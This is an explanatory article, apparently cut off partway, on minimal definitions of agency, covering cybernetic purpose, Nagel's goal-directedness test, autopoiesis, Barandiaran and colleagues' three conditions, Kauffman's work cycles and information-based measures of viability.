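# Minimal criteria for agency in self-organising and predictive systems

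## What a minimal definition of agency has to settle

In philosophy, biology and cognitive science, an agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. A person is the standard example. Researchers disagree about what acting requires, and so about whether an insect, a bacterium or a robot is also an agent. A minimal definition of agency is the weakest set of conditions that separates agents from other physical systems. Researchers looking for such a definition leave out deliberation, language and moral responsibility, which only some agents have, and ask what the simplest agent has that a rock or a cloud of gas lacks.

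*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) points out that the same physical laws hold in an empty room and in a room with a person in it. The laws alone therefore cannot account for the difference between the two rooms, which must lie in how the matter in them is organised or behaves.

### Four puzzling cases

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from the examples of a small robot, a protocell, a gliding bird and a tremor. They ask whether the robot, a wheeled Khepera of a kind common in laboratories, is an agent just because it can move around an arena, whatever its controller or body is like. Its parts move as one unit, but its designer decided what belongs to the robot and what counts as its doing well. Whether it is an agent therefore depends largely on whether an agent has to determine those things for itself.

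The protocell in this example, a very simple cell-like chemical system, pumps ions out through its membrane. Ions also drift across membranes unaided, so their crossing alone doesn't settle whether the protocell is an agent. We would want to know whether the protocell's own chemistry drives the pumping, and whether the pumping helps keep that chemistry going.

A gliding bird seems to be acting, since slight movements of its wings determine where it goes, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. Nobody calls the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease her action, even though her own muscles supply the energy and her own body is the source of the movement. Defining action as supplying the energy for a movement therefore gets both cases wrong. The tremor lacks a norm, meaning a standard by which what a system does can succeed or fail, because nothing the person needs or wants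 sets such a standard for the shaking. Barandiaran and colleagues base their definition of agency on three conditions they draw from such cases: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

### Too much, too little, and undefined words

A definition of agency can be too broad. If an agent is anything that responds to its surroundings to keep some quantity steady, then a thermostat is an agent. Defining an agent as anything that forms and maintains an ordered structure would include storms. Some writers accept one or both of these results, but counting more things as agents makes the word "agent" less informative.

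A definition of agency can also admit too little. The book chapter *Agency* uses intention, inhibition, and credit or blame to distinguish agents from fire and wind, which also control things to some degree. These criteria also exclude bacteria, and probably most animals, so they work better as an account of responsible human agency than as a minimal definition.

Many standard definitions have a different defect. They explain agency in terms that need explaining just as much. Barandiaran and colleagues collect several examples. Russell and Norvig's 1995 AI textbook defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Maes (1994) defines it as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment, and Kauffman (2000) as a system that can act on its own behalf. To apply these definitions to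 a bacterium swimming towards sugar, we would have to know whether it perceives the sugar or the sugar just sets off a chemical reaction, and whether its swimming is an action or only a movement. Anyone who could answer would already know whether the bacterium is an agent. The thermostat is no easier to classify, because one can choose to view its metal strip as a sensor and its switch as an effector.

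The terms in a definition of agency are hard to make mathematically exact. Biehl formally defines entity, action and perception for simple model universes governed by the same rule everywhere, but does not define the pursuit of goals. Under the proposed test, a pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Living things pass, since half an organism is rarer than a whole one, but Biehl notes that soap bubbles pass as well. Agency therefore requires more than being an entity, and the missing condition seems to involve goals.

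### Self-organisation and negative feedback

Nobody designed the bacterium, so an account of minimal agency has to allow for organised things that arise without a designer. In self-organisation, local interactions among a system's parts produce order across the whole system, with no outside controller arranging them. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below can break up into a regular pattern of circulating cells, although each bit of liquid responds only to the heat and pressure next to it. On a larger scale, a tropical storm forms when warm, moist air rises, its moisture condenses and releases heat, and the heat draws up more air. As long as warm water sustains it, the storm keeps its shape while the air passing through it changes.

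The storm grows by positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change. Negative feedback works against a change. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and turns on the heater when the room is too cold. The size of the error controls the response, which reduces the error. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives a bodily example, fever, taken from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, which studies control and communication in machines and living things. When body temperature rises, vessels near the skin widen and the person sweats, and both lower the temperature.

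Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that purpose is a matter of negative feedback. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think about systems that act to close the gap between their present state and a target.

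Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only what an object does to its surroundings, not its inner structure. They call behaviour purposeful when it can be interpreted as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its movement tends towards no final condition, even though somebody made the clock for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does behave purposefully, because signals from the target correct its course as it travels. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" (from the Greek for "end" or "goal") for behaviour that, like the torpedo's, is controlled by the remaining error relative to the goal.

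Their evidence includes a comparison between a machine and a patient with damage to the cerebellum. A machine that overshoots while following a moving light will swing back too far, overshoot again by more, and finally miss. When the patient tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, until the water spills. This similarity suggested to them that voluntary movement depends on the same sort of error correction. The similarity is only in outward behaviour, but it supported the point that physiologists and engineers could study purpose without appealing to causes that lie in the future.

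Two features of the 1943 scheme matter for later definitions. The first is that only active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, can be purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring as passive, along with the flight of a thrown object, so a soaring bird cannot have a purpose. Another early account of the cybernetic work, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, treats information travelling round a closed path as important and energy as irrelevant, which leaves no obvious reason to exclude the bird. The second feature is the phrase "may be interpreted", which Rosenblueth and colleagues admit is vague. They defend it by pointing to voluntary action, where they take purpose to be a physiological fact. A person who decides to drink, for example, selects the drinking and not the muscle contractions. This defence helps with people but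 leaves unexplained what makes an interpretation of a torpedo correct.

### Nagel's two marks of a goal

In work from 1961 and the 1970s, the philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the cybernetic idea into a more exact test based on plasticity and persistence, which Tugby sets out in detail in *Teleology*. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts to stay on course when something gets in the way.

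The formal version involves a system S, a candidate goal state G, and the components of S that affect whether S is in G. Suppose S is in G, and one component changes in a way that would take S out of G if everything else stayed the same. Nagel calls this a primary variation. S is goal-directed towards G if the other components then change so that S later returns to G, or at least moves towards it.

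A thermostat wired to a heater is goal-directed on Nagel's account. Here G is a room temperature of about 20 degrees. Someone opens a window and the air drops to 16. If the heater stayed off, the room would stay cold, so this is a primary variation. The metal strip bends, the circuit closes, and the heater warms the room to 20 again. It would have done so from 14 or 18 (plasticity), and if another window opened halfway through, the heater would run for longer (persistence). The heater can't cool the room in a heatwave, but Nagel allows for such limits by making goal-directedness a matter of degree, which depends on the range of disturbances the system can correct.

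The test excludes the knee-jerk reflex, an example of Nagel's that Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. The reflex lacks persistence, although a built-in programme controls it. But a marble in a bowl passes the test, because it returns to the bottom from any side and after any moderate push. A pendulum passes too, because it returns to its lowest point in the same way. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, treats it as obvious that neither has a goal, and examines the proposed repairs to the test one by one.

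Nagel required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. This excludes a simple pendulum, because the force that pulls the bob back follows from its displacement by a law of nature. Bedau replies that a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature has two independent variables but is no more goal-directed. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't exclude every pendulum either, since one with a steel bob above a magnet has them. Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the correction would exclude systems that are goal-directed, because the correction matches the disturbance in any such system that works properly. In his last version, Nagel requires this match to come from the way the system is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. A steam engine's governor, for example, stops tracking the engine's speed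 once someone unhitches it. Bedau answers that a marble in a bowl meets this condition too, since it stops returning to the bottom if the bowl is shattered.

Another option is to accept that the marble has a goal to a very slight degree. Tugby thinks this may be better than adding conditions, and it keeps the ranking most people want, with the homing missile far above the marble. Nagel resisted it because the label would then fit nearly every process and so distinguish nothing. His worry seems decisive for a minimal definition of agency, because a scale without a zero gives no point at which agency begins.

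Behaviour alone also cannot identify failure, because it shows where a system tends to end up but not where it ought to. Suppose the strip in a thermostat warps, so that the thermostat holds the room at 26 when its dial is set to 20. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 26, so on a simple reading of the test, 26 is its goal and the thermostat is achieving it. Bedau raises this difficulty about defective systems in general, and Tugby counts goal failure as the most serious problem for the cybernetic approach.

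### Six test cases

Six cases are useful for comparing definitions, because each puts pressure on a different point.

- **A gas in a container.** The container fixes its limits, and the gas does nothing to keep itself together. A definition that admits it has failed.
- **A storm.** It organises itself and lasts for days on a flow of energy. Beni and Friston hold that people can have goals and the weather cannot, so even those who describe both in the same mathematics need some way to tell them apart.
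- **A thermostat.** It corrects errors, but somebody else chose the setting, and nothing it does keeps the thermostat itself in working order.
- **A bacterium.** It swims towards food by changing how its flagella (whip-like filaments) rotate, and it would die without the food. It has no nervous system.
- **A robot.** It may sense, move and even plan better than the bacterium does, but its makers built it, repair it and set its tasks.
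- **A person.** Nobody disputes this one. The difficulty is that many human goals have little to do with staying alive, and some run against it.

### Three families of answer

Definitions based on self-maintenance address the problem of failure. Self-maintenance is activity by which a system helps to keep itself in existence. If a bacterium has to find sugar or fall apart, swimming away from sugar is a mistake by a standard that comes from the bacterium's own condition, not from a designer or an onlooker. The thermostat has no such standard, so the warped strip is a fault only for the people in the room.

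A second family of definitions treats an agent as a system that one can describe as inferring the state of the world and, in stricter versions, the future results of its own actions. Rosenblueth and colleagues hinted at this in 1943 when they distinguished an amoeba, which just follows a source, from a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. The modern versions mostly draw on the free energy principle, the claim that any system with a suitable statistical boundary can be described as making inferences.

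The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability *p*, or −log₂ *p* in bits. Suppose a model of a heated living room gives a probability of 1/2 to an air temperature of about 20 degrees and 1/1024 to one of about 5. A reading of 20 then has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a reading of 5 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Surprisal is relative to a model, so a reading of 5 might have low surprisal in a model of an unheated shed in winter. High surprisal does not imply that anyone feels surprise.

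A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes, including actions, produce observations. For the living room, it might give the probability of each thermometer reading for every combination of heater on or off and window open or shut. Whoever has such a model can use it to infer from a low reading that the window is probably open, or to predict the reading an hour after the heater is turned on.

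A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. In a simplified bacterium, for example, the sugar outside affects the inner chemistry only through receptors on the surface, and the inner chemistry affects the outside only through the flagella. Someone who knew the exact state of the receptors and flagella would learn nothing more about the inside by measuring the sugar. The blanket is part of the probability model and may or may not coincide with a physical boundary such as a membrane or skin.

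The remaining family of definitions starts from how an observer interprets a system. In the best-known version, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals is a good way to predict what it does. Economists and decision theorists often represent such goals with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone might give 10 to a sunny picnic, 0 to a rained-out one and 6 to an afternoon in a museum. If she maximises expected utility, she will choose the picnic only when the chance of sun is above 60 per cent. An observer who sees enough of her choices can infer numbers that fit them.

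Interpretive definitions again raise the question, left open by the 1943 essay, of whether goal-directedness is objective. Suppes quotes Nagel doubting that the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Physicists before Newton, after all, thought that falling bodies had the goal of reaching their natural places. Bedau objects to one simple non-objective definition, on which a system has a goal when people take an interest in its end state. On that definition, there were no goals before there were people, undiscovered organisms have none now, and someone who cared enough about a marble could give it one. A serious interpretive definition needs a firmer basis than the observer's interest, and the usual candidate is predictive success.

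## Agency as self-maintenance

Definitions based on self-maintenance take the living cell as their model. In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making", to describe how a cell produces itself. Reactions inside the cell make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. In *Autopoiesis* (1974), Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe classed all living things as autopoietic systems and simulated a minimal one on a computer.

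*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes a schematic protocell with three reactions: A → B + W, B → C + M, and C + F → 2A. W is waste that leaves the cell, M is a molecule that joins the membrane, and F is food. Because the last reaction makes two molecules of A, the cycle ends with more A than it began with. If B yields M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the cycle runs down.

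The same circular pattern might exist outside chemistry. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, explain that Varela defined autonomous organisation without reference to the cell's materials, as a network of processes that depend on and regenerate one another, and so mark the system off from its surroundings. Metabolism is the standard example. Patterns of nerve activity, or habits that keep one another going, might also be examples. Whether an artificial system could be organised this way remains an open question.

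In 1968, the philosopher Hans Jonas drew a conclusion about purpose from the same facts about metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism constantly replaces its material and lasts only by taking in matter and turning it into more of itself. An organism is therefore precarious, meaning that it would fall apart if its own activity stopped.

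Jonas interpreted metabolism in terms of freedom, self-concern and intrinsic purpose. Hverven (2021) describes this reading as a central inspiration for enactivism, the school of cognitive science that grounds the mind in the organisation of living bodies. We can observe that a cell must keep working to last, but describing this as self-concern is an interpretation that goes well beyond the chemistry. Weber and Varela (2002) nevertheless argued in *Life after Kant*, on the basis of autopoiesis, that organisms have real purposes. They opposed the common view in biology that natural selection only makes organisms look purposeful.

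Self-production alone does not make a cell an agent. Stapleton and Froese point out that a cell whose surroundings supplied everything it needed could go on producing itself without ever moving, and some bacteria that live inside other organisms come close to this. Most cells lack such surroundings and have to regulate how they interact with their environment. This regulation is central to the definition of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009.

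### Individuality without an observer

Barandiaran and colleagues start from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. An agent must therefore be a system, but an observer can draw a line around almost anything and call it one. A table with its pen, paper, computer and lamp is a "workplace" only because the collection is useful to whoever works there. Gravity holds a planetary system together and mechanical links hold a clock together, but what belongs to the clock as a clock still depends on somebody's interest in telling the time.

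Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. If every individual depended on an observer for its boundary, the observer, who is also an individual, would need another observer, and the explanation would never end. They quote Jonas, who held that an organism owns its identity, unlike an artefact, which gets its identity from people.

The regress argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that at least one individual must need no observer to draw its boundary. A human being could be that individual, so it doesn't follow that every agent must be like this. Someone who thinks a delivery robot is an agent can say that people drew its boundary and that people are self-defining organisms. The argument does show that the robot's individuality depends on people, and that a definition relying on observers in every case would leave the observers themselves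 unexplained.

### Interactional asymmetry

A system and its surroundings always affect each other. To count as acting, a system has to contribute something to this exchange that its surroundings do not. Barandiaran and colleagues call this condition interactional asymmetry, and they consider and reject two ways of making it precise.

One proposal is that an agent supplies and channels the energy for what it does. This separates a cell that pumps ions from one that bursts as water flows in, and a bacterium that swims from one that drifts in a current. But it wrongly excludes a gliding bird, since the wind powers its flight. A defender could reply that the bird's small wing movements cause the flight, but that would abandon the criterion, because those movements don't supply the energy.

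Another proposal is to measure statistically how well earlier changes in the system predict later changes in the environment, and to call the system the agent if its influence is strong enough. The usual measures assume that the statistics of the data stay constant over time and that the interactions are only weakly non-linear, which may not hold in most of the cases that matter. They may also fail to distinguish a person who dives off a cliff into the sea from one who falls. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air resistance determine nearly all of both descents. The physical difference lies in a split second at the edge, and a statistical measure would probably miss it without a large sample of nearly identical descents.

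The condition that Barandiaran and colleagues adopt is weaker than causation. An agent is able, at certain times, to change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They express this in three equations:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is a part of Q
```

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. The top line gives the rate at which S changes, which depends on both S and E, and the next line does the same for E. Q is all the conditions and constraints that shape these two rules. The first two lines treat the agent and environment alike, because swapping S and E would leave equations of the same form. The bottom line breaks this symmetry by making a change in p, the part of Q that the agent can alter, depend on S during an interval T. There is no matching line in which the environment regularly alters p.

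The diver starts in contact with solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in S, takes her over the edge. This changes p, because she is now in free fall, and S and E then develop under new conditions. The other person goes through the same change in conditions, but a gust of wind or a loose stone causes it. Ten metres from the edge, the diver's movements would only have made her hop forward, so the effect of an action depends on the rest of Q as well as on the agent. Because T is a limited interval, she can be an agent without controlling every moment of the fall.

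Someone who trips over his own feet also changes p through his own movements, and the equations do not distinguish him from the diver. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetry does not fully capture how an action is directed at an outcome, and they use the condition on norms to account for this.

They also admit a weakness in the equations, which is that the modeller can often choose what counts as a parameter and what counts as a variable. If we add p to the list of variables, the bottom equation becomes one more rule of change, and the asymmetry seems to disappear. They argue that some constraints, including the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be treated this way, but they still want a more principled account. This is a particular problem for them because they rejected boundaries that depend on an observer, and here an observer's choice of model may decide whether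 a system is an agent.

### Norms from precariousness

Barandiaran and colleagues derive an agent's norms from its precariousness, and deny that a designer or an observer can supply them. These norms are not laws of nature, because an agent can violate them, which is impossible with a law such as gravity. The protocell's reactions, for example, have to run at suitable rates, and its surroundings have to supply food, or the whole network stops. The cell must therefore act in certain ways to continue, and it can fail to do so.

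An imbalance can provoke a response from the whole system even when it does not itself endanger the system, and that response may prevent a more serious danger later. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a habit or a pattern of brain activity, and not only a metabolism, could have conditions for its own continuation, and that these conditions could govern behaviour much as hunger does.

In minimal cases they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. They recognise that people usually apply "norm" to a procedure or a limit, and "goal" to a particular state, such as reaching a place or grasping an object. They merge the two because both describe a condition that a process must achieve. This is adequate for asking whether a bacterium can fail, but it obscures a difference. A limit such as "do not run out of sugar" rules out some futures without favouring any of the rest, whereas a goal in the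 everyday sense picks out a particular state.

### The full definition and five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues briefly define an agent as an autonomous organisation that can adaptively regulate its coupling with its environment, according to norms established by its own viability conditions. In their longer definition, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if two conditions hold.

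1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - S is a network in which every process depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, so that any process on its own would tend to run down.
   - E is the set of outside processes that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which S specifies and which in turn depend on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively.
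   - S alters the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - The resulting change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

None of these terms presupposes agency, so the definition avoids the circularity of defining an agent as something that perceives and acts. It also gives a way to find a system's boundary without first deciding what the system is for. For example, the Sun is not part of a plant, because the plant depends on the Sun but not the reverse. A beaver's dam is harder to classify because the dam and the beaver depend on each other, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether such features of the environment belong to the agent.

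Taken literally, the last clause counts a change as adaptive only when it helps, so a bacterium that swims into poison is not acting at all, rather than acting badly. This would remove the possibility of failure, which norms were supposed to explain. The clause makes better sense as a description of what a kind of modulation usually does, which fits the paper's remark elsewhere that agents modulate their coupling systematically and repeatedly.

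Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the effect benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
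| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails every condition, because only the container limits it in space. In passive osmosis, water crosses the cell's membrane because of a difference in concentration. This may benefit the cell, for instance by balancing its sugar level, but the cell's organisation does not cause it. The person with the tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, and fails only the condition about norms. The kitten can live only within a certain range of temperatures, so the norm is its own, but its mother does the warming. A patient during an operation is in the same position. The bacterium meets every condition because its metabolism influences its swimming and the swimming keeps the metabolism supplied.

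The definition applies to one coupling at a time, so each verdict concerns a single coupling rather than the whole animal. A kitten that mews until its mother comes has altered the coupling to its own benefit, so the definition counts it as an agent in that respect. The five verdicts match what most people would say, but this is only weak evidence for the definition, because Barandiaran and colleagues drew their conditions from ordinary judgements about such cases.

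The definition's verdict on machines is more contentious. Barandiaran and colleagues say researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function somebody else has fixed. Stapleton and Froese reach the same conclusion about ordinary robots and software "agents", whose boundaries and standards of success come from outside. But the definition doesn't require life, so a machine with a self-sustaining organisation could qualify.

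Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge two open questions. They want the agent as a whole, rather than a fixed controller inside it, to do the regulating, but they do not explain how a system can respond to norms that arise from all its parts together. They are also unsure how to treat a reflex, which helps the organism but runs independently of the rest of it.

### From "needs" to "ought"

The step from precariousness to norms faces an objection that goes back to Hume, who held that we cannot deduce what ought to be from what is. "The bacterium will fall apart unless it finds sugar" is a conditional fact, like "the fire will go out unless it gets air". We don't infer from the second that the fire ought to get air, or that it made a mistake by going out. To conclude that the bacterium ought to find sugar, we seem to need a further premise, that it ought to continue existing, and we cannot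 derive that premise from chemistry.

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) remarks that his definition of an agent, which he builds from reproduction and physical work, jumps the gap between physical description and value "definitionally". Once we say that a bacterium acts on its own behalf, we have already accepted that something has value for it. He suspects that this is legitimate because his definition states the minimum physical conditions under which it becomes natural to talk of doing and value. That may well explain why biologists talk this way, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

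A better reply is that the bacterium's need for sugar helps to explain its behaviour, whereas the fire's need for air does not explain what the fire does. Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh, who argues that in a mechanism the effect depends on the cause, but in a goal-directed system the means also depend on the goal. If the goal stays the same and the circumstances change, the means change systematically. When the sugar is on the other side of the dish, the bacterium's swimming tends to take it there, but a fire deprived of air does nothing different to get more.

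Walsh's test resembles Nagel's plasticity, and a thermostat also passes it. Precariousness alone seems to count a fire as an agent. The reply works only if the two criteria are combined, so that a system must vary its activity in ways that secure the conditions for its existence, and must exist only because of that activity. The system's organisation then sets a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer. Bacteria that multiply in someone's lungs meet this standard, but it doesn't follow that they should survive or that anything matters to them. The standard is enough for a minimal definition, which requires only that a system can succeed or fail, but it falls short of what Jonas meant by self-concern.

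In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object to the idea on different grounds. Their example is Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. They argue that if the organisation of his bodily processes is enough to produce the climbing, his purpose is superfluous. They require that purposeful behaviour be measurably different, at least in principle, from behaviour without a purpose, and that the difference not consist in bodily factors that physiology already explains. They speculate that purpose will show up as extra unpredictability in the body's processes.

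This criticism is a problem for anyone who thinks of a norm as an additional force. Barandiaran can answer it because he locates the cause in the organisation itself. He compares this with sifting flour, where the size of the sieve's holes explains which particles get through, and the path of each particle adds little. In an organism, unlike a sieve, the selector and the things it selects belong to the same system. On this view, "a bacterium has a norm" is a true and useful description of how the bacterium is organised. Froese and colleagues would reply that this view is one step from eliminating ends altogether, and it does give up the claim that norms do anything beyond what the organisation does.

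### Kauffman's alternative: work and reproduction

Kauffman starts from the same bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient, but defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. Work here means a constrained release of energy. For example, hot gas pushes a piston when a cylinder keeps it from spreading in every direction. To complete a cycle, the engine has to return to its starting state, which it does by linking a spontaneous process to one that has to be driven.

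Kauffman illustrates the definition with a hypothetical chemical system. A DNA strand of six units joins two strands of three units into a copy of itself, a reaction that von Kiedrowski had achieved in the laboratory in 1986. In the hypothetical version, the breakdown of a compound called pyrophosphate supplies energy that drives the copying past the point where it would otherwise level off. Energy from light then rebuilds the pyrophosphate. The phosphate released by the breakdown speeds up the copying, and pyrophosphate slows its own rebuilding until little of it is left, so copying and rebuilding alternate. Kauffman reports that he and his colleagues wrote equations for the system and that it behaves as described. The system runs only while a supply of short strands and light keeps it away from chemical equilibrium.

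*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains that Kauffman considers reproduction vital to an agent, while the autopoietic tradition of Maturana and Varela treats self-maintenance as more basic, since a cell must be able to hold itself together before it can divide. Ordinary cases support Maturana and Varela's view. A mule looks for food and avoids danger but cannot have offspring, and it would be strange to call it an agent only because its cells can divide.

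Kauffman's chemical system probably fails the 2009 definition. It has no membrane, and it consumes short strands and light without regulating its access to them. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly object that a 2002 chemical model by Kauffman and others deals with building an individual and not with how the individual interacts with its environment. Nothing in the example corresponds to the bacterium's swimming, which prompted the definition.

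Kauffman comes closer to the self-maintenance view when he asks where constraints come from. An engine needs a cylinder to do work, but somebody had to do work to make the cylinder. A cell does work to make lipids, which form a membrane, and the membrane changes which reactions are likely to happen inside it. The cell also does work to build enzymes, which direct the release of more energy, and so on until it has built a rough copy of itself. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) calls it "constraint closure" when a system's work builds the constraints that make that work possible. A car lacks constraint closure because it did not make the cylinders in which it burns fuel. Constraint closure is very close to autonomous organisation described in terms of energy, although it too does not cover regulating an environment.

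### Agency as organisational emergence

In 2025 Barandiaran restated the three conditions and asked how systems that meet them could arise from ordinary physics. Rocks and planetary systems hold together without using up energy, and they do nothing to maintain themselves. Tornadoes and the convection cells in a heated liquid depend on a flow of energy, and their overall pattern helps coordinate their parts. A tornado has some of the asymmetry of an agent, since it changes its surroundings in ways that calmer air cannot, but it can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes.

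Convection cells also lack parts with different roles, because every molecule of the liquid contributes to the pattern in much the same way. In a chemical network, by contrast, a molecule's shape determines which reactions it takes part in, so different molecules can help maintain the network in different ways, and a molecule that speeds up its own production will become more common. Barandiaran calls the result organisational emergence and contrasts it with structural emergence, in which a pattern follows in a law-like way from the components and their conditions. He says the line between them is not sharp. Large rotating thunderstorms fall in between, since they have distinct parts and individual histories but little capacity to adapt.

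Energy has a bigger role in this version than it had in 2009. Barandiaran treats the inability of rocks and planetary systems to perform work as a reason not to call them agents, and he cites Kauffman's cycle of work and constraints to explain how effort can come from within an agent. But he still does not require an agent to power its own movements. He notes that a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule, can set millions of people travelling to another country, while pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. The gliding bird can therefore still be an agent, as long as its metabolism does the work of keeping it alive and able to steer.

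## Viability and the hard cases

A starving bacterium, like a well-fed one, keeps producing itself until it dies. Self-production is all or nothing, so a norm based on it alone allows only one kind of failure, death. But swimming away from sugar seems to be a mistake long before it kills the cell, and a little sugar seems better than none. To account for this, the norm has to come in degrees.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added degrees through a property he called adaptivity. It depends on a system's viability region, the set of conditions in which the system can go on existing. A bacterium's viability region is like a space with axes such as temperature, acidity and energy reserve. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, detect whether it is moving towards or away from the edge of this region, and it acts to slow or reverse any movement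 towards the edge.

Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve drops below 10 units. One cell has 30 units and is losing 2 a minute, so it has ten minutes left. Another also has 30 units but is gaining 2 a minute. Both are alive and 20 units above the threshold, so bare self-production doesn't distinguish them. An adaptive cell would change direction in the first situation and carry on in the second.

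A cell with a thick wall might survive a wide range of temperatures without responding to any of them, which would make it tough but not adaptive. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains that, for Di Paolo, a system can produce itself but have no way of compensating when conditions get worse. Di Paolo treats self-production as all-or-nothing and adaptivity as a matter of degree. On his account, only an adaptive system is an agent.

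It is harder to identify what inside the system responds. If every reaction in a cell slows in proportion to its food supply, the cell is starving but not responding to starvation. A response requires some part of the cell to change in a way that the rest does not, for example by making the flagella reverse more often. This suggests that adaptivity requires a regulator with some independence from the metabolism it protects. But such a regulator can also malfunction while the metabolism is fine, or keep working as usual while the metabolism fails.

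Barrett finds an ambiguity in how enactivists, including Di Paolo, use the term "norm". Their explicit definition is purely negative, in that a norm only forbids certain states. Yet they also say adaptivity helps make the lives of autonomous systems richer, which seems to require something more positive. In the example of the two cells, adaptivity applies to a cell that is near the edge or heading for it. If a cell has plenty of everything and faces no threat, adaptivity gives it no reason to go one way rather than another.

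### Measuring what a system needs to know

An adaptive system needs information about its surroundings, which suggests a way to measure adaptivity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose that information is meaningful to a system if it causally affects whether the system keeps existing. Their measure applies to any physical system, so it can be used to compare a rock with a bird.

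They begin with a viability function, a number for how far a system still exists at a given time. Their preferred choice is negative entropy:

```
V = −S(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)
```

Here *x* is a possible state of the system, *p(x)* is the probability that the system is in that state at the end of the period of interest, and *S* is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many states. *V* is zero if the final state is certain, and becomes more negative as the probability spreads over more states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy because very few arrangements of matter are alive. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as living ones. If a system's probability is spread over a large share of the possible arrangements, the system is almost certainly dead.

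Next, we scramble the correlations between the system and its environment. Suppose there are many birds, and each has hidden food in its own forest and remembers where it is. We keep the same birds and forests but put each bird in a forest at random. This replaces the joint probability *p(x, y)* of a bird's state and a forest's state with the product *p(x)p(y)*. We then let time run and measure the value of the information as the difference between the birds' viability and what it would have been had they stayed in their own forests.

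Over a year, the birds do much worse after the swap, because they can't find their food. If we instead swap rocks between fields, the rocks crumble at about the same rate as before, so the value of whatever information a rock has about its field is close to zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert get the same result for hurricanes over an hour, as long as the new surroundings are also warm ocean under cool air. If the sample included storms over cold water, which tend to be weaker, swapping would put some strong storms over cold water, and the value might come out higher.

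The total value doesn't show which information matters. A system might have one bit about which of two places contains food and a thousand bits about things that make no difference to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore partially scramble the correlations by merging some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. They look for the scrambling that removes the most information without changing viability. The amount that remains is the system's semantic information.

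Their worked example is a simulated agent in a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where it is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats as soon as the food is at most one location away. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy "death" state from which it has almost no chance of returning.

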